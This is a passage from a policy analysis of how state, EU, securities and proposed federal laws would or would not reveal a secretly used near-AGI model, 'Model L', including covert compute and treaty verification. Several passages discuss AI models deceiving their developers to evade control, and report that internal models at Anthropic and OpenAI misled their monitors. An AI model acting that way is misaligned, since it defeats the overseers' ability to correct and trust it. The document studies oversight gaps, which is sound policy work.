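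The summaries are about risk, and the law defines a *catastrophic risk* narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

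That definition covers much of Kokotajlo's first danger, loss of control, but leaves out most of his second, in which a few people use an obedient AGI to take power. An obedient system has not evaded anyone's control, and if executives direct it closely, it is not acting without oversight. The law also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. A company could therefore honestly conclude that its internal AGI posed little catastrophic risk as California defines it, even if the system gave its leaders an enormous advantage over everyone else.

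A summary could also leave out most of what matters about a model's abilities. The statute doesn't require it to include the model's name, its test scores or how much research the model does. Suppose Example Labs writes: "We assessed the risk that our internal systems could evade our control. With our present monitoring, we consider this risk low." That might satisfy the law, but an official reading it would not learn whether the systems were slightly better than the public ones or close to AGI.

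The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that makes none has nothing to summarise. The law partly closes this gap by requiring each large developer to publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and by making it an offence to break that framework. But the company writes the framework, so it could promise an assessment only once staff use a model "extensively" and decide what that means. The company may also replace the three-month timetable with another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing. In New York and Illinois, officials must approve any change to the schedule.

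California exempts the internal-use summaries from its public records law, and the office that receives them must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The law lets the office and the attorney general pass incident reports and certain employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and it requires the office to review incident reports. It has neither provision for the summaries. It also gives the office no power to ask for the full assessment or inspect the model. New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies.

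The statute's opening findings support more openness than this, stating that public trust would benefit from "increased awareness of" frontier AI capabilities. Its closing section justifies the secrecy by stating that publishing assessments of internal use could threaten public safety. That is a good reason to withhold a description of how a model got past its monitors, but a weaker reason to withhold the model's existence.

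New York could fix some of this without passing another law. The RAISE Act lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services write regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. A regulation requiring large developers to publish a short quarterly statement about their best internal model would be the closest thing in American law to Kokotajlo's leaderboard. Developers would probably challenge it in court, since the Act's examples of possible additions, such as information shared after an incident, are much more modest. The legislature has already retreated once, by amending the original bill to remove a requirement that large developers hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

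### Illinois's audits

Illinois kept the audits, so from 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is following its framework and the Act's other transparency rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents.

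An auditor checking how a company handles the risks of internal use would have good reason to ask which models its staff use, so the audit offers the best chance under any of the state laws of discovering a hidden system. But the auditor is only required to judge compliance, not to list every model, and the company may require the auditor to work on its premises without taking notes or copies.

The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. It also sends the redacted version to Illinois. If state officials ask to see the report, the company may still withhold trade secrets and security matters. If the auditor discovered an unreported model and the company redacted the model's name and abilities as trade secrets, the state might know little more than the public did.

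### The European duty to notify

The EU requires notice earlier than any of the state laws. Under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, a general-purpose model presents *systemic risk* if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met".

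A developer usually knows well in advance that a model will pass the threshold, because it has to set aside the chips before training starts. Recital 112, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives this reason for expecting notice before training ends. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission's guidelines also say that a company may have to notify before training is complete. If Example Labs used all 200,000 of its chips for a single run, at the speed assumed earlier, it would pass the European threshold in about 35 hours and the American one in about two weeks. The Commission could therefore learn of the model months before it was able to do research.

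But the notice is mostly about compute. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* says the notice must include the estimated amount and how it was calculated. Every serious frontier model passes 10²⁵ operations, so a notice doesn't distinguish a system near AGI from an ordinary new product. The guidelines also treat further training by the same company as part of the original model's lifecycle, so a company that used reinforcement learning to make a notified model much stronger might not need to send a second notice.

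The public sees even less. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, but the Act does not require the list to include their capabilities. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, and a company could argue that even the name of an unannounced model is one.

It is less clear whether the duty applies to a model that nobody outside the company uses. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a *provider* is someone who puts a model on the market or an AI system into service, as the text in SpringLex's *Article 52 Procedure* shows. Read together, these definitions suggest that a company has no duty to notify the Commission about a model it never sells, so early notice would be due only for models it intends to sell.

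In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission reads the Act more broadly and says the rules also cover models used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Suppose an unreleased model writes most of the code and designs most of the experiments for a chatbot that a company sells in Europe. The Commission could argue that the company couldn't provide the chatbot without the model. The company could answer that this use is research and development, which the definition excludes, and that its staff built earlier chatbots without the model.

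The Commission's argument grows stronger as companies automate more of their research, because a company that relies on an AI to do its research can no longer easily claim that it could manage without the AI. But the argument is weak for a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has no product that a model could be essential to. Until a court decides the question, a developer that wants to keep a model secret has a respectable legal argument for not telling the Commission about it.

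The Commission can still designate a model that a company hasn't reported, once it learns the model exists. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes a system in which a panel of independent scientists alerts the Commission to such models. The panel could respond to a leak or a suspicious result, but like any outsider, it would have difficulty noticing a model the company had kept entirely secret.

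Under the more detailed Code of Practice, signatories send the Commission their safety framework and, before putting a model on the market, a report on its risks and safeguards. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Meta declined to sign but must still obey the Act. The report on risks and safeguards would be much more informative than a compute figure, but it is due at release, so a company can delay or avoid it by keeping the model internal.

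### Six months with Model L

Suppose Example Labs finishes training Model L, which is close to AGI, in February 2027. From 1 March to 31 August, the company uses it to automate nearly all of its research. Its revenue is well above $500 million, it sells an older model in Europe, and some of the staff who use Model L work in New York. The company obeys every law as written, and nobody leaks information.

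The table gives what each law would make the public learn, and when.

| Law | If Example Labs releases Model L on 1 September 2027 | If it never releases Model L |
|---|---|---|
| California | A summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, on 1 September | Nothing |
| New York | The same, on 1 September | Nothing for certain; officials may mention it in a yearly report that begins in January 2028 |
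| Illinois | The same, on 1 September, in machine-readable form | Nothing in 2027; perhaps a redacted passage in an audit report in 2028 or later |
| EU | The model's place on the list, perhaps earlier than 1 September, and possibly a summary under the Code | Nothing, unless the Commission decides that the Act covers the model |

In every case, Example Labs can lawfully keep Model L secret from the public for the full six months. If capabilities doubled every month, the faster rate considered earlier, they would improve 64-fold in that time. Even on 1 September, the company would not have to say when its staff started using Model L or how much research the model had done.

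Officials would know a little more, because Example Labs would send the three states two rounds of summaries and the Commission might have received a notice before training ended. A worried official in New York could pass the summaries to other parts of government. New York's yearly report may also include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, provided it doesn't reveal trade secrets or endanger security. California's yearly report covers only incidents, so it would not mention a model that had caused none.

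New York's RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Example Labs could therefore avoid the law altogether by running Model L elsewhere and blocking its New York staff from using it.

Example Labs would have to tell the states more if Model L misbehaved. Their definition of a *critical safety incident* includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly misled their monitors, which might meet this definition, depending on how dangerous the behaviour was. If Model L caused an incident of this kind in July, Example Labs would have to tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, and California within 15 days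 of discovering it. The public would have to wait until January 2028 for California's and New York's yearly reports, which combine incidents and leave out the companies' names.

An engineer who wanted to warn people about Model L would have trouble using the whistleblower rules. California's new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and she may not be one of them. The state's general whistleblower law still protects other staff, but she would need a violation to report, and Example Labs has not committed one. The new rules protect a safety employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public without alleging a violation, but only if the report goes to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, and not to a newspaper.

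All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Example Labs announced in June that none of its models could evade its control, and its own tests of Model L showed otherwise, the attorney general could sue. But these provisions probably would not cover a false claim that Model K was the company's most capable model, because that claim is not about catastrophic risk.

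California's law could also fail if the company and the White House keep the secret together. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A contract for secret work on Model L could forbid Example Labs from telling state officials about it, and the company could then argue that it no longer had to give California a summary. The New York and Illinois laws have no such exception.

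### Penalties and enforcement

Fines would apply only if Example Labs broke the law, for example by leaving Model L out of its assessments. For comparison, Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. OpenAI had not confirmed the figure, which works out to about $133,000 a minute.

| Penalty | Time to earn it at $70 billion a year |
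|---|---|
| $1 million (one violation in California, or a first one in New York or Illinois) | 7.5 minutes |
| $3 million (a later violation in New York or Illinois) | 22.5 minutes |
| $10 million (two missing summaries in all three states) | 75 minutes |
| $2.1 billion (3% of turnover, the EU's maximum) | 11 days |

The third row assumes that a court would treat each missing summary as a separate violation. Even then, the fines for hiding Model L from all three states for six months would total less than an afternoon's revenue, too little to deter a company whose plans depend on secrecy.

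A lawsuit might be a stronger deterrent than the fine, because the attorney general would have to describe the violation in court, and the public might then learn about Model L. But the attorney general must first find out about the violation, and nobody else can sue for these penalties.

The EU's maximum fine is large enough to worry a board of directors. But it is set at 3% of turnover in the previous financial year, so it lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. If revenue tripled in a year, the cap would be 1% of current revenue. A company without revenue could still face a fine of up to €15 million, whereas the states' civil penalties would not apply to it. The Commission can also demand documents and access to a model, and can fine a company for supplying misleading information. These powers are more useful for finding a hidden system than any the state offices have, as long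 as the Act covers the model.

Little of this has been tested in practice. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect by late 2026. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. California's law had been in force since January, but no penalty under it, or under the EU's rules for these models, appears to have become public by November. The lack of known penalties doesn't show whether companies are complying, because outsiders would have no way of noticing if a developer never sent California its summaries.

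### Stock-market disclosure

Companies listed on an American stock exchange have some additional reporting duties, but these do not require them to announce AGI. Companies like Alphabet and Microsoft must promptly report certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, but a new capability is not on the list. It would probably not appear in their quarterly reports either, unless managers expected it to change the company's results.

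American law also treats silence differently from a half-truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main rule against securities fraud only if it made another statement misleading. Under that rule, Alphabet could therefore say nothing about an internal AGI. But investors would have a case if Alphabet told them that AI was still years away from doing its researchers' work while a model was already doing most of it. The same rule applies when a private company sells shares.

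Insider trading rules may be a bigger nuisance for a secret project. People who know something important about a company that the market doesn't must either disclose it or not trade the company's shares, and the same rule applies to a company buying back its own shares. AGI would surely count as important. While they kept the secret, the project's leaders could not trade the company's shares or start new buybacks, and investors might notice and ask why. Executives can avoid some of these restrictions by setting up automatic trading plans before they learn the information.

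Companies with shares on a European exchange have a broader duty to publish, as soon as possible, information that would significantly affect their share price. But they may delay if immediate publication would harm their legitimate interests, the delay would not mislead the public, and they can keep the information confidential. A company building AGI in secret would probably claim to meet all three conditions.

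## Government and foreign projects outside the rule

The laws in force bind only some companies, so several kinds of project could escape them.

| Project | Why a company reporting rule misses it | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Classified government programme | The government is not a covered developer | Congressional oversight, leaks, foreign spies |
| Contractor doing classified work | Publishing a report could be a crime | The same, and gaps in the company's usual reports |
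| Developer below the threshold | It owes no report | Compute records, unexpectedly good results |
| Project abroad | The law has no force there | Chip sales, satellite images, intelligence |

### What the laws exempt

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private firm. The exclusion refers to systems, not general-purpose models. A company that sold one model to both hospitals and an army would therefore still have to notify the European Commission about it, while a company that built a model only for an army would have a strong argument that it did not have to.

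An American state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress clearly allows it. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require Army bases to get state permits for their air pollution. Under the same rule, California, New York and Illinois could not demand quarterly summaries from a federal AGI laboratory.

Contractors are a harder case, because states can usually apply their ordinary laws to them. If the Defense Department hired Example Labs to build Model L, New York's reporting duty would still formally apply. But disclosing classified information can be a federal crime, and federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law. California's law also does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract.

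The government can also issue a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, forbidding an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application. This power matters less for AI, because a company can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent, and an order covering an algorithm would not obviously stop the company from publishing a test score.

Congress could close gaps that the states cannot by requiring federal agencies and their contractors to write the same capability report as everyone else, with a classified version for the intelligence committees. Congress already receives annual reports on the Pentagon's special access programmes, its most closely guarded work. For the most sensitive of these, though, the defence secretary can limit reporting to the senior members of each party on the defence committees.

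A fixed compute threshold misses more projects as methods improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. A system that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁶ in just over two years, and a developer could then build it without crossing the American threshold. To address this, a law could also cover any developer whose model matches the best public models on standard tests.

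### What the Manhattan Project shows

The Manhattan Project, Kokotajlo's precedent for a secret government project, cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. At first its leaders paid for it from general military funds. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who ran a committee investigating waste in war spending, began asking about one of its plants, but he stopped when Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to.

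*The New World*, the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, reports that the project came to need more money than its leaders could easily hide. In February 1944 Stimson and two colleagues told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb, and in June they told four senators. These members helped get the funding approved without a debate. Truman received a full briefing only on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became President.

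Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, was studying stolen reports on American atomic research by the middle of 1943, according to David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. The Speaker of the House did not hear of the American bomb project until months later. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, later gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

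Kokotajlo's claim that the Soviet Union found out while Congress did not is slightly too strong, since a handful of members knew. But those members had no experts of their own and had agreed to keep quiet, so they were a weak check. The history supports his main point that a government can hide an enormous project from its own legislature and still fail to hide it from its chief rival.

The Manhattan Project shows that a reporting duty on companies might achieve little. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran plants at Oak Ridge. These were large firms with shareholders, and they kept the work secret because the government asked them to.

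The analogy is less useful for estimating how long an AGI project would stay secret today. The Manhattan Project took place during a war, and in 1943 the government asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy. A Cleveland newspaper still published a story in March 1944 about a secret city in New Mexico run by J. Robert Oppenheimer, but it didn't reveal the bomb. A modern government would have to take over companies with millions of customers and thousands of employees who never agreed to military secrecy, although it would need far fewer people once AI did most of the research.

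In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. A reporting rule would make a similar silence easier to notice. If Example Labs had published a capability report every quarter for two years and then stopped, readers would ask why. A government running a secret project at the company could avoid this by having it keep publishing reports on its commercial models, but the company would then have to omit the secret model from a report that claimed to be complete.

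### How the United States could take over AGI development

In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how such a project could work, without taking a position on whether it is likely or wise.

The government might not have to nationalise anything. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can compel companies to accept contracts that promote the national defence, and can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to it. Officials could first require the leading developers to work for the project and then reserve most of the advanced chips for it. Other companies could still train frontier models in theory, but would not have the compute. Hastings-Woodhouse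 notes that a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but that it is contested whether the plan is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

A reporting rule for companies would become much less useful after such a takeover, because the companies could keep filing honest reports on the systems they still controlled while the project held the most capable ones.

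Hastings-Woodhouse would have the project's technical teams report to its leaders every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability on a specified list, and whenever *effective compute* grew by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. At the time, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, while Anthropic's used a factor of four and Google DeepMind's a factor of six. Over a hundredfold increase, those rules would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests respectively. Hastings-Woodhouse would also have the project set its reporting thresholds well below the level at which it had to pause, so that its leaders had time to react.

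For emergencies, the paper suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously, and the law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

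Other checks would limit what the leaders could do with the reports:

- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block the training of a new model or an expansion of its permissions.
- Leaders and technical staff could both order an emergency pause.
- Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks, and a separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
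- A geopolitics team would prepare for crises such as theft of the model's weights, an adversary's AGI or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

These measures address loss of control better than concentrated power. The reports would go to the board, selected officials in the executive branch, the auditors and the risk team, all of them inside the project or the administration. If the President appointed a friendly board and ignored the auditors, people outside might not find out. Congress could reduce this danger by appointing some of the board members and giving them the right to brief the intelligence committees. It could also require the project to disclose publicly each quarter that its best system exists and what it can generally do, as companies would have to under a reporting rule.

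Centralising the work would not by itself keep it from China. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, described *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which concluded that Chinese spies could get into every new American AI data centre. Its authors told him that an unredacted version had circulated inside the White House. The report argues that a national project would need new data centres with security designed in from the start, and counterintelligence operations to disrupt rival projects. It warns that such data centres take years to build. If a project began sooner, foreign spies might know more about it than most of Congress, as happened in the 1940s.

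### How much compute China could hide

*AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, recommends an agreement and estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could cheat on it by secretly diverting between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

The estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently but still fails to get unambiguous evidence of a violation. The United States might well have ambiguous evidence, such as a missing shipment or an unexplained power line. The share is a fraction of the world's compute when the deal starts. If the median share is about 0.4%, near the geometric middle of the range, the world would have roughly 400 million H100-equivalents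 at that point, so even a tiny fraction would be a lot of chips.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, the median project could perform 10²⁶ operations, the American reporting threshold, in about 46 hours. It could complete a run a hundred times larger in a little over six months if it could connect the chips well enough to use them together, which would be harder if it had to scatter them among hidden sites. If the chips were actual H100s, they and their cooling and other equipment would need about two gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips would need less. The covert Chinese project in *AI 2040* operates under a hydroelectric dam, which would help it hide its power use.

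The 1.5 million figure is an estimate of the chips China could acquire, and it doesn't account for later detection. Suppose the United States had a 3% chance each month of finding proof of a secret project. A project that needed only a six-month training run would have about an 83% chance of finishing undetected, while one that needed three years of research would have only a 33% chance. Later detection therefore protects much better against a slow project than against one whose developers already know what to train.

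The main dispute is over what the hidden chips could do. A reader of a LessWrong post by one of the plan's authors argued that a human brain needs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the project could run a simulated brain at 100 times normal speed. In three months that brain would gain 25 years of experience, and the project could then train copies of it in 10,000 different specialities. The arithmetic is correct, but estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several orders of magnitude, and the project would also need to know how to write the program.

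One of Plan A's authors replied that algorithms spread to secret projects while compute does not. The plan therefore restricts progress in algorithms and lets the world's lawful compute grow, so that secret projects fall further behind. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that if the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly turn all this lawful compute to the research they had been preventing. The reader then asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to pursue.

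One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan thought that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to punish the spread of advanced AI research, while American and Chinese officials would still work in each other's laboratories. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then learn of the algorithm, and each could secretly run it. This objection is strong, because inspectors who watch large data centres will not notice a system that needs only a small one. The first commenter conceded that the situation would be very bad even if only the two governments had the algorithm.

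The estimate is also uncertain because its authors had different intuitions about covert projects, and they want further research. One of them thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if the agreement started after AI had automated much of AI research. China could then hide a better AI system along with the chips, and would need less time to benefit.

Without an agreement, China would have no need to hide a project from American treaty inspectors and could give it far more than 1.4% of the world's compute. The question would be where it got the chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites Institute for Progress forecasts that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres overseas and another 7% from smuggling. The forecasts predate Washington's November 2026 restrictions.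 Data centre owners have records of the compute they rent out, so a law could require them to report very large customers, but smuggled chips may leave no honest record.

China may not want such a project. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, not to achieve AGI. This testimony is useful evidence about public policy but offers little evidence about a small secret programme, and China's priorities could change if an American company announced that it was close to AGI.

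### What a treaty would need

A treaty could cover government laboratories and foreign companies as well as domestic ones, but its members would have to find undeclared projects. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented at the IASEAI conference in 2026. They believe nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, so their agreement would stop progress towards it, whereas a reporting rule would only make progress visible.

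The United States and China would lead the coalition. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The ban is strict enough to rule out training runs like those behind some models that are already public. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the limit.

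To enforce this, members would first find the existing chips. Scher and colleagues list supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, satellite and other public information, spying, whistleblowers and *challenge inspections*, in which one country demands to inspect a particular site in another. Members would then track every new chip from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

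The table shows how long three groups of chips would take to reach each threshold at the same speed as before. The group of 200,000 is Example Labs' whole stock.

| Chips | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 200,000 | 2 minutes | 3.5 hours | 2 weeks |
| 1.5 million | 17 seconds | 28 minutes | 46 hours |

The cap of 16 chips makes sense on these figures, since the owner of one unmonitored group would need five years to reach the banned scale of 10²⁴ operations. A cheat who combined a thousand groups, costing about $500 million, could reach it in about 43 hours if they worked together perfectly, though slow connections between sites would make this take considerably longer. A project as large as the median in *AI 2040* could break the ban in less than half an hour, so inspectors would have to find it before it started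 training.

Limits on compute would not be enough, because better algorithms make it possible to train a more capable model with the same 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can think about an algorithm anywhere, and any progress made in secret reduces the compute needed.

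The proposal acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will does not exist. According to the proposal, the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but advances in AI could make it less effective. It also estimates that an American pause without China might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, which is why it calls for a global agreement.

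The public might learn nothing from such a treaty. Chinese inspectors might discover a secret American project and report it to Beijing, and the two governments might then agree, at Washington's urging, to keep it confidential. The agreement would therefore need to allow inspectors, and preferably require them, to publicly disclose any undeclared system.

### The American dialogue with China

The two governments have started to talk about AI, but on a much smaller scale. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that they had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are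 nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

Neither statement promised an exchange of information about what each country's models can do. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the governments had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other.

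The plans became a little more specific in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing methods could make test results easier to compare later, but it doesn't require either side to share them.

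President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports.

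None of these public accounts describes an exchange of capability information. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That agenda would leave out models that a company or state never intended to release.

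The incident channel could help with accidents. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. A secret AGI that stayed under its owners' control might never cause such an incident. Triolo added that before either government could warn the other, it would need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would have to agree on which ones to share. Exchanging capability information would need similar groundwork, because Washington cannot tell Beijing about an American model that its developer has kept secret from both governments.

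## Federal bills and the opposition to disclosure

Congress could require American developers to tell the federal government about unreleased models, and by early December 2026 some members had written bills that would do part of this. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

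### The three bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. She published a section-by-section summary on 19 November, but the full text was still unreleased ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released draft text of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

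| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | Introduced in July; revision under way | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate |
| Reach over unreleased models | July version: the government could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Tests before staff start using a model, as well as before release | Approval before release |
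| Who checks | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Safety standards | No binding federal standards | The government sets standards that models must meet | A model needs a licence |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to uncover a secret project at a covered developer. Under the state laws, Example Labs could use Model L for six months and send officials only vague summaries. Under this bill, government evaluators would test Model L before the company's researchers began using it. The company's leaders could still try to hide the model, but the evaluators would be working in the same building.

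The bill would also let CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. To enforce a growth limit, CAISI would need to know how quickly each company's internal models were improving, the figure Example Labs gave under "pace" in its report on Model K.

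Most of these measures would begin 18 months after the bill became law. If the President signed it on 3 January 2027, the first day of the new Congress, they would start in July 2028. Capabilities that double every four months would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders, but couldn't use it against a model the Secretary didn't know about. A short bill that only required developers to list their most capable internal models could take effect much sooner, since it would need no new evaluators or standards.

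MONITOR would require a licence only for release, so a company that kept Model L for its own researchers would not need one. Every rule that depends on release has this weakness.

The FRONTIER Act would require companies training frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But the July version would have exempted the outside assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, as PolicyRisk explains. It would also have let developers keep sensitive material confidential as long as the regulator got an unredacted copy.

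The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "increased transparency from frontier labs" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), but do not say there what companies would publish. Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills mentions no public report on unreleased models. All three would mainly improve what the government knows, so they would help against a company acting alone. They would help much less if the company and the President kept the secret together, because the new regulator would belong to his administration. The independent organisations would also depend on the administration to some extent, because an under secretary of commerce would license them under the July FRONTIER Act, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

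Two other proposals partly address Kokotajlo's concerns. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their successors on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This is the measure most likely to reveal an automated research programme, but it would help the public only if CAISI published its findings. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would have developers disclose material safety and security risks. However, a company with a secret AGI that obeyed its leaders perfectly might say it had no such risk to disclose.

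### The White House accord

The Trump administration prefers voluntary promises. In September 2026 the President signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as largely voluntary, with measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though it left room for later regulation. Trump has called the approach "self-policing" and, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, called the agreement "morally binding".

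The Super Intelligence Force, the federal task force that Jay Clayton leads, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so most of the audits will come after that date. AP reported no requirement that the companies publish the results, and a voluntary accord could not legally force them to. Illinois will require companies to publish redacted audit reports, but not until 2028.

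An audit could expose a hidden model if the accord let auditors see compute records, choose whom to interview and speak publicly about omissions. Without those terms, a company could hire a reputable auditor to examine the safety of its public models and receive a good report while Model L ran in the same data centre. Safe Superintelligence, the company most likely to keep a powerful system to itself, did not sign the accord.

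### What companies and the administration support

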